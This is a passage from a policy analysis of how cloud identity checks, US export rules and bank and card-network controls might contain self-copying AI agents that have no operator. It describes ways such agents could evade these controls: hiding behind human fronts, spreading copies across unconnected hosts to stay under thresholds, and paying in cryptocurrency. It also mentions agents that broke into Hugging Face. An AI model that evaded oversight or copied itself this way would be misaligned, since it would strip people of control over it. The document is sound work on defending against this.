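These methods work fairly well in the laboratory. One group of researchers trained a classifier on data from over 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at MIT, and it told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers had mostly generated the data by running the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

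The error rate matters even more when the target is rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers renting one server each, and ten of them are agents with no operator. A classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time about both groups would flag nine or ten of the agents and about 500 other customers, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Assuming 95 per cent accuracy is also generous, because the MIT classifier sorted jobs by type of model, and nobody has shown that a classifier can sort them by whether a person is in charge.

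There is little reason to think power consumption could distinguish an autonomous agent from a company's coding assistant. An agent running GLM-5.2 on a rented server keeps the model in memory, uses the chips heavily while it reads and writes, and leaves them partly idle while it waits for a web page or a program. Between these bursts it exchanges small amounts of encrypted data with outside services. The coding assistant does the same, and may itself be an agent, with an operator who checks on it every morning. The two differ in who is responsible for them, which does not affect how much power they use.

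Heim and colleagues do not try to solve this problem. Their method first filters out all but the largest jobs, which excludes the vast majority of a provider's customers. A developer can disguise a large training run by using the chips less efficiently, but the waste may be too expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. An agent running on one server would not need a disguise, because the filter would already exclude it.

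Some weaker clues might be useful in combination. A provider could look for accounts opened from an IP address inside a data centre, or for dozens of accounts that load the same files in the same order and then behave alike. Many legitimate software companies automate their sign-ups and servers in this way, so a provider could reasonably question a customer because of these clues, but not close the account.

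Reading customers' data would tell the provider more, but it also raises the strongest privacy objection. Businesses keep medical records and trade secrets on rented machines. Heim and colleagues call routine access to code and data unacceptable, and cloud contracts generally rule it out. Confidential computing is a possible compromise. It uses special hardware to hide the data from the provider while letting the customer prove a particular fact about the job. Customers might one day use it to prove which model they are running, but this would be of limited use for detecting agents, since thousands of ordinary businesses run the same open-weight models.

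### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has proposed or adopted four measures that bear on who may rent advanced chips.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Customers covered | Smallest rental covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule for cloud firms, January 2024 | Apparently still only a proposal | Foreign customers of American cloud firms and their foreign resellers | Any |
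| Chip export rule, January 2026 | In force since 15 January | Remote users of certain chips exported to China and Macau | Any |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026; apparently not law | Foreign users, as later rules might specify | Left to later rules |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 | Companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | More than 12,000,000 TPP |

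#### The 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce's January 2024 proposal came closest to covering a customer as small as an agent. American cloud firms would have had to identify all their foreign customers, whatever they rented, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. For a company, this would have included identifying the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over it or held at least 25 per cent of it. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit used the same test for its company-ownership rule.

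The ownership threshold is easy to avoid. If five people each own 20 per cent of a company, all of them fall below it, so the provider has to find out who controls the company, which is much harder to establish from documents. An AI agent cannot legally own shares. If it gave instructions to a company through a person hired to pose as the company's owner, the form would list that person as the 100 per cent owner and would show nothing irregular.

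The proposal also left out American customers, so an American operator or front could have rented the same server with no new check. Heim and colleagues report the opposite criticism, that identifying every foreign customer would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. They took no position on that broader measure.

The proposed requirement to report foreign customers who train very large models was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposed identity checks could in principle still go ahead, because they are based on an order Trump signed in 2021 to combat malicious cyber activity. The department seems not to have issued a final rule.

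#### The January 2026 chip rule

The next measure came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming that it will refuse them. In return, the exporter must describe the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users, such as military and intelligence bodies. It must also list any intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there.

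If the recipient rents the chips out, it must also agree not to give models trained on them to anyone the exporter hasn't disclosed. These conditions have no minimum size, so they formally apply even to someone who rents a single H200 in Shanghai. But the screening is for forbidden organisations. A lone agent with a plausible civilian name would be on no list, so the screening would miss it unless the recipient went beyond the rule and asked every customer for proof of identity. BIS expected the change to produce only about 100 more licence applications a year.

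#### From renting to exporting

For most of this period, American export controls covered chips but not their rental. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy.

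The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by giving the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. The November rule still places conditions on the chips, which suggests that the bill has not become law. Even if enacted, it would give the department power over foreign users and let it decide whom to check.

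The November rule is the most important of the four. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The full text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another listed country. Data centres have to investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners. A centre that already serves such companies has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

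It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, though the public can still comment. It still applies after the sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that later changes its customers may need a licence even if it had nothing to do with the original purchase.

#### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The rule counts a volume as significant above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about

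$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

or 95 servers of eight chips. One such server has a TPP of about 126,000, just over 1 per cent of the threshold. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in memory, so a server that runs GLM-5.2 also comes to about 1 per cent. If 16 agents share that server, more than 1,500 agents fit under the threshold.

Renting 760 chips at $2.50 an hour would cost $45,600 a day. In the previous section's growth model, each copy of an agent runs on its own server and the number of copies grows by 7 per cent a day, so one copy would take a little over two months to become 95. Even then the rule would probably not apply. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up computing power within one data centre, or across centres networked to work as one, so 95 copies spread over 20 unconnected hosts would not count together.

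These rules are aimed at Chinese companies and very large users, and BIS does not claim otherwise. An agent with no operator has no headquarters or parent company, so the rule's main question would have no meaningful answer for it. The rules could still help indirectly, because data centres that build up staff and software to investigate who owns their customers could later use both for other purposes, much as banks added sanctions checks to existing systems.

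### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has no general requirement that cloud firms identify their customers. Its main cybersecurity law for the sector, the NIS2 Directive, requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but it requires verified customer details only from domain-name businesses. The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but its duties fall on the developers of large models rather than the firms that rent them chips. Britain's rules for cloud firms cover the security of the service, not the identity of the customer.

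China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, domain registration and online publishing. The large Chinese cloud firms apply real-name registration to mainland accounts. Registration applies from the first small server, so it comes much closer than anything in the American rules to what a control on agents would need. As with other identity checks, an account that a real person registered still counts as registered after that person has lent, sold or forgotten it.

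### What a rule for a single agent would need

A rule that could cover a single agent would first need a far lower threshold. A threshold of 100,000 TPP would cover anyone renting a full server for GLM-5.2, but it would miss an agent using a sixteenth of that server (about 7,900 TPP) or running a small model on one H100. To cover those, the rule would have to apply to practically every rented AI chip. An agent that calls a hosted model needs only a cheap ordinary server, with no AI chip. Checking everyone who rents one would mean checking the people who run a large share of the world's websites.

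Identity checks would also have to cover resellers, who buy capacity in bulk and rent it out in smaller amounts. The large provider sees one well-documented business customer, and only the reseller knows who is using each machine. The 2024 proposal addressed this for foreign resellers. Firms that sell inference by the token would need separate rules, because Heim and colleagues exclude sellers of ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. Without such rules, an agent that was refused a server could buy the same model's output from one of these firms.

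#### Repeated checks

An account can outlast its operator or change hands. A provider could therefore ask the registered customer to confirm periodically that they still control the account, perhaps on a live video call, and suspend it if nobody appears.

The effect of repeat identity checks depends on how soon they come. The growth model's invented figures can illustrate this, assuming that each copy can open an account but always fails its first repeat check. If that check comes after 30 days, growth falls only from 7 to about 6.6 per cent a day, because most copies in a fast-growing population are younger than 30 days. The check would have to come after about ten days to stop the growth, before each copy has had time to pay for a replacement. Calling every customer after ten days would inconvenience legitimate customers, so a provider might reserve the early check for new accounts that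 rent AI chips and have no established business behind them.

#### Matching across providers

When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began splitting their money into smaller amounts to stay under the limit. Banks call this structuring, and Congress eventually made it a crime.

Heim and colleagues think that structuring would be difficult for the developer of a frontier model. If the threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten large providers to stay below it, which would greatly reduce performance. Agents do not face the same difficulty. A training run performs worse when it is split up because its chips have to exchange data constantly, but copies of an agent can work separately. Placing each copy with a different host barely affects their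 performance and protects against losing them all at once.

Providers would therefore have to share information about their customers. American competition law may restrict this, although Egan and Heim point to official statements that allow companies to share information on cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms learn which names appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. This would find an operator who signs up with several providers under one name, but it would not connect 40 accounts opened in the names of 40 fronts.

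#### Privacy, cost and flight

Identity checks at this scale raise objections that the 2023 and 2024 proposals largely avoided. A register of everyone who rents a server would cover journalists, dissidents and students as well as agents, and governments would ask to see it. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also note that European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, so a US requirement to identify European customers would probably be challenged in court too.

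The cost of identity checks would fall hardest on small hosts, which have no compliance department. If a proper check cost $20, it would add 4 per cent to a first day's server bill of $480 but raise the cost of a $5 trial to $25. Regulators would also have to enforce the duty to check customers. In the United States, banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A host with ten employees in a country with no such regulator has even less reason to comply.

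Customers could also move. Both papers warn that strict rules in one country would push the riskiest customers to places with less scrutiny. An agent can move more easily than a company because it has no staff or office and its weights can be downloaded wherever it goes. The papers' main remedy is an international agreement, with a body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards and possibly a ban on selling advanced chips to countries that don't join. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security makes a similar threat. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions or new licence requirements against them, though a government seems unlikely to start a trade dispute over a few dozen servers.

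### Whether GPU rental can be locked down

People who discuss runaway agents on AI safety forums disagree about how much identity checks matter. Some think buying computing power is one of the easier things to stop, because an agent needs an account and a means of payment, and every machine it rents has an owner who can switch it off. They expect that if such agents became a serious danger, governments would pressure the providers, who would start asking for passports within weeks. Others reply that GPUs are on sale almost everywhere. Gamers, universities and small businesses own millions of them, many firms rent them out with few questions, and an agent needs to find only one firm that will accept its money.

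The first group can point to the concentrated ownership of the largest data centres. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. Leading American technology companies own most of them, and a government could easily contact all the owners. But eight H200s draw 5.6 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of that capacity, and fit in a rented cabinet in an ordinary office building. The concentration therefore makes training easy to supervise but does little to narrow down where an agent could run.

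The disagreement is partly about model size. An agent that needs two servers of H200s to run Kimi K3.1 Pro has to find a host with expensive equipment, and that host's lenders, insurers and chip suppliers could all insist on identity checks. For an agent that can manage with a small model on a gaming card, the second group seems clearly right. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute also support the second group on present practice. Agents did well at getting through providers' websites in 2025, and the law for small customers has not changed in most countries since then.

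Prices may matter more than either group thinks. Locking down the large providers could be useful without making rental impossible. If hosts that don't check identity charged 15 per cent more, either because they knew why customers came to them or because their equipment was worse, the increase alone would stop the growth in the model above. But some of those hosts are open markets where anyone can rent out a GPU for cryptocurrency, and their prices can be lower than those of the large clouds.

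The first group also tends to assume that somebody has already identified the agent. Providers can act quickly against a named account, and in an emergency they might agree to suspend every customer who had not shown a passport. That would stop agents with no operator, but it would also suspend a great many legitimate customers who had never been asked for identification. A provider that had checked its customers in advance could suspend far fewer of them, which is perhaps the best argument for starting with identity checks on rentals of AI chips while agents are still few. An agent with a willing operator would keep running through the emergency, because the operator could show a passport.

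## Banks and card networks as a control on what agents can spend

Most hosts require a card or bank transfer before they start a server, so an agent that rents computers needs a way to pay. Unlike most compute providers, banks must legally identify their customers, and they keep monitoring accounts after opening them. Banks and card networks have also spent years trying to cut off sellers who want to keep taking payments, so there is some evidence of how well such cutoffs work.

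### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent rents the $480 server with its operator's Visa card. A wallet, an app or service that stores the card details, checks the purchase against any limits the operator has set and sends the details to the host. The host's payment processor forwards them to the host's bank (the acquiring bank). That bank then asks the operator's bank (the issuing bank) for approval over Visa's network.

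*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) lists what the issuing bank can consider: the seller's bank and country, a code for the seller's line of business, the amount, and how much money the cardholder has. If the bank approves the payment, it reserves the money at once and transfers it about a day later. Nothing in the request shows whether a person or a program chose the server, unless the wallet or network has added a label.

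| Who | Refuse | Delay | Reverse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Withholds the card details | Asks the operator to confirm | No | Alerts the operator |
| Issuing bank | Declines the request | Holds it for a fraud check | Disputes the charge for the cardholder | Must report suspected crime |
| Card network | Can exclude a bank or processor that breaks its rules | Rarely | Sets the rules for disputes | Passes complaints to banks |
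| Acquiring bank | Closes the seller's account | Holds back part of the seller's income | Takes disputed money from the seller | Must report suspected crime |
| Seller | Rejects the order | Waits for the money to arrive | Gives a refund | If it chooses |

The effect of a reversal depends on whether the agent is buying or selling. If an agent pays with a stolen card, the card's owner may dispute the charge weeks later, and the host then loses $480 for computing the agent has already used. If the agent is the seller, a disputed charge takes money from the agent. If a seller has disappeared, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund, so it has a strong reason to check sellers before accepting them.

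Banks also charge risky sellers more. McCoy and colleagues report fees of under 2 per cent for an ordinary shop and 10 per cent or more for a high-risk one. The high-risk shop's bank also commonly holds back another 10 per cent of revenue for 90 to 180 days. In the growth model, deducting this combined 20 per cent from income made the population shrink, at least until the bank began releasing the money it had held back. The bank would not need to know that the seller was an agent. But an agent with a wider profit margin could afford the same terms.

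Reporting a suspicious payment is slower than refusing it. A US bank must report suspicious transactions totalling $5,000 or more to the Treasury, generally within 30 days of noticing them. An agent paying $480 a day would pass that total in 11 days, but the bank would still need a reason to find the payments suspicious. A report does not freeze the account, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about it. If the number of copies of an agent grew by 7 per cent a day, one copy would become seven or eight within those 30 days.

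### The account holder behind the agent

Under US rules, a bank's customer must be a legal person, such as a human being, a company or a trust, and an AI agent is none of these. The payments consultant Birch (2026) writes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that behind every agent is a real legal entity whose account pays the bill. The operator may have given the agent a card, a front may have opened an account for it, or the agent may have stolen someone's details. Some cryptocurrency wallets, however, need no account holder.

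When an agent spends from a person's bank account, police and courts have someone to find, and the agent's dependence on that person may also limit how long it can keep operating. A bank normally freezes a customer's account when it learns that the customer has died, which would stop an agent from spending on its late owner's card. If the owner has only lost interest in the agent, the account stays open and the agent can keep spending.

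Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), which summarises a discussion held in June, records that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Several participants thought this was less new than it sounds, because the law already copes with automated trading.

The uncertainty matters most when an agent spends more than its operator wanted. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers. But the Consumer Bankers Association warns in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the limit may not apply to someone who voluntarily handed over a card or login, so consumers could have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The lawyer Lande instead expects a potentially dramatic increase in what banks owe (*New Reg E Liability*, 2026). Congress wrote that exception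 for cards given to another person, and it is unclear whether a court would count software as a person.

When criminals trick people into sending them money, British rules make the sending and receiving payment firms split the cost of reimbursement equally, up to £85,000. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in the same way, which could expose payment firms to large losses. Such a rule would give banks a reason to cap what agents spend. It would do less to restrict an agent that supports itself, because an operator who is happy with the agent's purchases wouldn't dispute them.

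### Denton's proposal

Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, published his argument in 2025 on a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views. He begins with "unhobbling", the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's term for changes that make a trained model much more capable without much extra computing power, such as giving it a web browser. Denton sees access to money as another example, since an agent that can pay can hire people, advertise and buy computing power to copy itself.

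A bank or regulator can later withdraw this access, which is why Denton calls his approach "reversible unhobbling". If fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated, the authorities can relax the controls. He suggests five:

- Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
- Payment firms would manage more tightly the software connections, or APIs, through which agents reach them. A firm could, for example, give each agent its own access key and cancel that key without closing the operator's account.
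- Agents' wallets would have limits on what they may pay for, or on the number and value of their payments.
- Firms would flag unusual payments by agents and pass them to someone for review.
- Authorities would prepare powers in advance to deny agents service in high-risk situations.

Together, these measures would create a two-tier financial system in which people keep their present freedom and agents have less. Denton leaves open who should run it. A central bank could hold the emergency powers, consumer regulators could keep the register and industry could set the software standards, or a new authority could do all three.

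Most of the scheme depends on registration, because a bank can only apply special limits to an agent's wallet if it knows which wallets agents control. An operator could give an agent the password to an ordinary account instead. If registered wallets had a limit of $500 a day and personal accounts had none, an operator who wanted an agent to spend more would have a good reason not to register. An agent with no operator would have nobody to register it. The emergency powers have the same weakness, since they would work fastest on agents whose operators had followed the rules.

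Denton argues that controls need not be perfect, only centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour difficult. Registration could do that if sellers refused to deal with unregistered agents. A bank could also look for signs that software is using a personal account, such as purchases at all hours or logins from a data centre. But plenty of people already use software to pay bills and trade shares, so these signs would produce many false alarms.

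### Whether an agent without money can act at scale

Denton's strongest claim is that "AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. This is broadly right about lawful business if financial access means using banks and cards. An agent running GLM-5.2 on its own server needs $480 a day, and most customers and suppliers use the banking system.

The case for spending controls is much weaker when the aim is to prevent harm. There is no sign that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed to buy anything, and an agent that spreads through hijacked TV boxes doesn't need to either. Losing access to money would only make it harder for such agents to hire people or rent better hardware.

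An agent can also use money without having an account. A front can pay the agent's bills, and a server paid for a month in advance keeps running after the bank closes the account. Denton acknowledges that cryptocurrency is a difficulty, but answers that most hiring and purchasing still involves the regulated system, and that an agent must pass through that system to exchange its tokens for ordinary money. However, an agent doesn't need to exchange its tokens if its host accepts them directly.

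Denton's proposal is therefore most useful against an agent that has to trade with ordinary businesses. It also helps with lesser problems than runaway agents. He mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking first. A $20 limit on the card would have prevented the purchase.

### What card networks offered by late 2026

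By July 2026, payment firms were encouraging purchases by agents. Birch reports that Visa announced live purchases by agents across Europe that month, with more than 30 banks and merchants taking part. Mastercard said that all its issuing banks in Europe could use Agent Pay, its service for agents. Consumers were interested too. Meta said that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of over $200.

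Both networks try to separate approved agents from other software. Visa has a directory of verified agents that merchants can consult. Mastercard says that only registered agents can transact through its service, and they pay with network tokens, which are substitutes for the card number. Because a token can be tied to one agent, a bank can cancel it without cancelling the customer's card. Denton proposed a similar control, but the networks adopted theirs mainly to prevent fraud and disputes.

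Other agent payment systems have had a less certain start. According to Clifford Chance, four technical standards appeared within about a year. One of them, x402, reportedly handled over 150 million transactions before its volume fell markedly. The fall made participants wonder whether incentives had inflated the early numbers. OpenAI withdrew its trial of instant checkout.

Many of the limits on what AI agents can buy come from contracts, and a card network can change its contracts much faster than a legislature can change the law.

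| Limit | Basis | Does it cover an agent that types in an ordinary card number? |
|---|---|---|
| Only registered agents may use Mastercard's agent service | Contract | Probably not, because it looks like any other online purchase |
| A spending cap chosen by the operator | Contract or software setting | Yes, if the bank applies it to the card itself |
| Cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised purchases | Card network rules, which go beyond US law | Unclear if the cardholder gave the agent the number |
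| Banks must identify account holders and report suspected crime | Law | Yes, but the check is on the cardholder |
| Banks must refuse people and organisations under sanctions | Law | Yes, if the cardholder or seller is on the list |

The Consumer Bankers Association favours more private rules of this kind and considers new US legislation unlikely in the short term. Its members are banks, which would have to comply with any new law, but its prediction has been correct so far.

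Some participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable expected merchants to choose which agents can buy from them, partly according to how strictly the agents keep to customers' spending limits. Participants discussed, for example, what should happen if a customer sets a limit of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. Unknown agents could then find it harder to buy, but a compute host that wants customers may not be very selective.

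### What Congress considered

US lawmakers discussed AI agents repeatedly in September 2026 but did not settle who must identify them. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* describes a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September. Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues dollar-like tokens called stablecoins, told the committee that agents need payment systems that never close. He warned that without American rules for stablecoins, agents might use foreign ones with weaker backing. Representative Bill Foster argued that a legally traceable person should stand behind any agent operating in finance.

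Foster's idea is the most directly relevant to agents with no operator, but it was a remark at a hearing, not a bill. The briefing memo, the House Financial Services Committee's *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026), lists only one piece of legislation, which concerns lending. A front acting for an agent would also satisfy the requirement, because a front is a legally traceable person.

On 10 September, House members from both parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to set standards for tracking what agents access, what they do and who built them, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Pushes AI Agents Into the Audit Trail* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI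 agents* (2026). Such liability might make developers more careful about publishing model weights, but it cannot undo the release of weights that are already public.

Senator Mark Warner's AI Agent Act, a bill from the summer, would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. It would also require large platforms such as Amazon to admit outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* (2026). The registry would make it easier to refuse unregistered agents, but the duty to admit outside agents could make refusing an agent riskier for a platform, depending on how Congress defined the agents covered by that duty.

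The argument about losses continued in December, when the payments company FIS proposed at another House hearing that the existing rules of whichever payment system an agent uses should decide who pays for a purchase the customer did not authorise (PYMNTS, *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings*, 2026). None of these proposals, as reported, would require a bank to check whether an agent is running a customer's account.

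### Cutting off the spam shops

The best evidence on whether payment firms can shut down an unwanted online business comes from shops that advertised drugs, fake watches and counterfeit software through spam email. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They traced the shops to 45 sales programmes, which supplied the websites, products and payment processing and paid spammers a commission.

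The researchers then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards. The issuing bank approved 76 of them, and 56 went through completely. The card records showed that only 13 acquiring banks handled the sales. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods.

That figure measures the share of spam, not of sales. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each programme by how heavily spammers advertised it, so a programme that advertised little and sold a lot would count for too little. They also assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same banks as the shops they had bought from. The concentration is still striking, and only one new bank appeared when the researchers kept ordering for another four months.

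*Click Trajectories* also compared how hard each part of the business was to replace. A new domain name could cost under a dollar, and new hosting was quick and cheap to find. A new merchant account, which lets a seller take cards, took days or weeks, and the researchers found no intermediary that would provide one in under five days. They therefore expected pressure on banks to hurt the shops most. The paper drew some scepticism at the time. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) noted that spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and doubted that closing the three banks would end spam.

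McCoy and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, soon had a chance to test the idea. They followed 40 drug and software programmes for about two years and attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. Meanwhile, owners of the copied brands began making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which identified the acquiring bank and threatened it with fines. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

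The researchers then looked at what happened to a programme's next sale after one of its accounts fell out of use.

| Next purchase from the programme | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks. The difference of three percentage points in the last row could easily be chance, because it comes from only 48 accounts. That row also combines two trades with different results. Among software sellers' accounts, 38 per cent of those with complaints were followed by no further successful purchases, compared with 18 per cent of the others. For drugs, the figures were 13 and 18 per cent, so there was no visible sign that complaints put drug sellers out of business.

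McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against software sellers to persistence. One large software company pursued every programme and complained about each new account as it appeared, until banks that specialised in risky customers no longer wanted the business. One participant in the sellers' private forums wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable.

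Being forced to change banks was expensive even for a seller that survived. The people trying to stop a programme could make a test purchase for tens of dollars, while a programme that lost its bank could forfeit the income the bank was holding back, often over $1 million.

#### How the sellers adapted

The shops soon tried to keep investigators out. Some telephoned new customers before accepting an order, or demanded a scan of a driving licence. These checks also drove away real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were now going through. Two programmes that sold software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse.

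Other sellers hid what they were selling. In 2010 about 90 per cent of drug sales carried the correct code for the seller's line of business. By the last two months of the study nearly 70 per cent carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car-rental agency. Some sellers tried Bitcoin and other alternatives, but apparently failed because most customers wanted to use a card. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy describes processors that share blacklists of suspected investigators.

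#### What carries over to agents

Like the spam shops, an agent that sells to the public needs card payments from ordinary customers. An investigator could buy something from the agent for a few dollars to identify its bank, then complain. If the bank closed the account, the agent would lose any income the bank was holding back, and any copies sharing the account might lose theirs too. An agent paid through a freelance platform has no merchant account to close, so the platform would have to act instead.

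It is less obvious who would complain about an agent. Brand owners were losing sales and had the money to keep ordering and complaining for months. No one has a comparable reason to pursue an agent that writes adequate reports for satisfied customers, except perhaps the freelancers it undercuts. The card networks would also need a rule that the agent had broken, and selling agent-written reports generally doesn't violate their contracts the way selling counterfeit software does.

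The studies contain little evidence about refusing an agent as a buyer. Levchenko and colleagues did suggest a measure on the buyer's side, in which American card issuers would refuse payments to banks known to serve spammers. Discover's *How to stop spammers* notes that similar restrictions already existed for some online gambling, and that the idea raised civil-liberties concerns. To control agents, issuing banks could refuse payments to hosts that don't check their customers. This would affect unregistered agents without anyone having to identify them, but it would also affect the hosts' other customers.

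### The small share of criminal money that authorities seize

The record against criminal money in general is much worse. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide probably seized around 0.2 per cent of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, calculated that EU countries froze 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1 per cent. Europol's 2023 assessment of financial crime still put the recovered share below 2 per cent.

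These estimates are rough because nobody has a reliable total for criminal income. If payment firms froze 2 per cent of an agent's income in the growth model, growth would fall only from 7 to about 5.8 per cent a day. Stopping the growth would require a freeze about six times as large.

Seizure rates also omit the accounts that banks refuse to open, the payments they decline and the crimes that people abandon because they can't get paid. A spam shop that closed after losing its bank might add nothing to the official total. The estimates are therefore a better measure of how rarely authorities recover money than of how hard it is for criminals to use it.

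The campaigns against spam also had a much easier task than ordinary anti-money-laundering work. Investigators knew which shops they wanted to close, could identify a shop's bank with one purchase, and came back when the shop reopened. A bank monitoring millions of accounts first has to notice the suspicious one. Payment controls would probably work best against agents that someone has already identified and is prepared to keep pursuing. They seem a poor way to discover agents nobody has noticed.

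### Wrongful closures and political pressure

Banks and payment companies that can cut off agents will sometimes cut off people too. Soulseek, a small file-sharing community, had been running for 17 years when PayPal stopped processing its donations. The digital-rights group EFF says this happened to Soulseek's owners twice, with no real explanation. A bank that suspected an agent was using an account might explain even less, because US law forbids banks to reveal that they have reported a customer.

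Payment firms also refuse to process payments for lawful activity that they or others dislike. The free-speech group FIRE has criticised terms such as Amazon Pay's, which exclude "occult materials" along with hate literature. In 2013 the large card companies said they would stop processing payments to websites that publish police mug shots and charge people to remove them. Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* (2013) also describes how Mastercard dropped an antisemitic organisation after campaigners complained. No court had ordered the card companies to act in either case.

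Governments can apply the same pressure quietly. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Department of Justice investigated banks and processors that served businesses it associated with fraud, particularly payday lenders. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of high-risk activities that included pornography and firearm sales as well as Ponzi schemes. *Money sex and power* describes the list as a de facto ban on paying for some legal goods online. When the payment company WePay refused a payment related to pornography, it blamed its processor, and ultimately the government. The operation's defenders said it targeted banks that ignored obvious signs of fraud, such as many customers disputing withdrawals. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

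In August 2025 President Trump signed an order on fair banking that told regulators to stop citing reputational damage when they criticise a bank's choice of customers. The order opposes account closures based on customers' political or religious beliefs or their lawful business, and calls for individual decisions based on objective risk. An operator whose agent earns money legally could argue that running it is a lawful business. A bank would then need evidence about that particular agent, since a general dislike of agents might not be enough.

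Supporters of controls on agents can answer part of this objection by choosing milder measures. If a bank mistakenly cancels an agent's token but leaves the operator's account open, the operator is inconvenienced but can still pay the rent. A spending cap does even less harm. Making measures reversible, as Denton emphasizes, also helps, although a small business that loses its payments for a month may fail before they are restored.

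Banks could also give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. British payment firms generally have to give 90 days' notice before closing an account opened since April 2026 and explain why, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. That protects customers like Soulseek's owners, but 90 days is a long time to leave agents with a working account if they are copying themselves. At a growth rate of 7 per cent a day, one copy would become more than 400 in that time. To restrict the agents without cutting off their operator, a bank could limit the account's payments to the operator's normal household spending until the appeal is over, if its contract and the regulator allowed this.

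## Cryptocurrency and computing markets that ask for no identity

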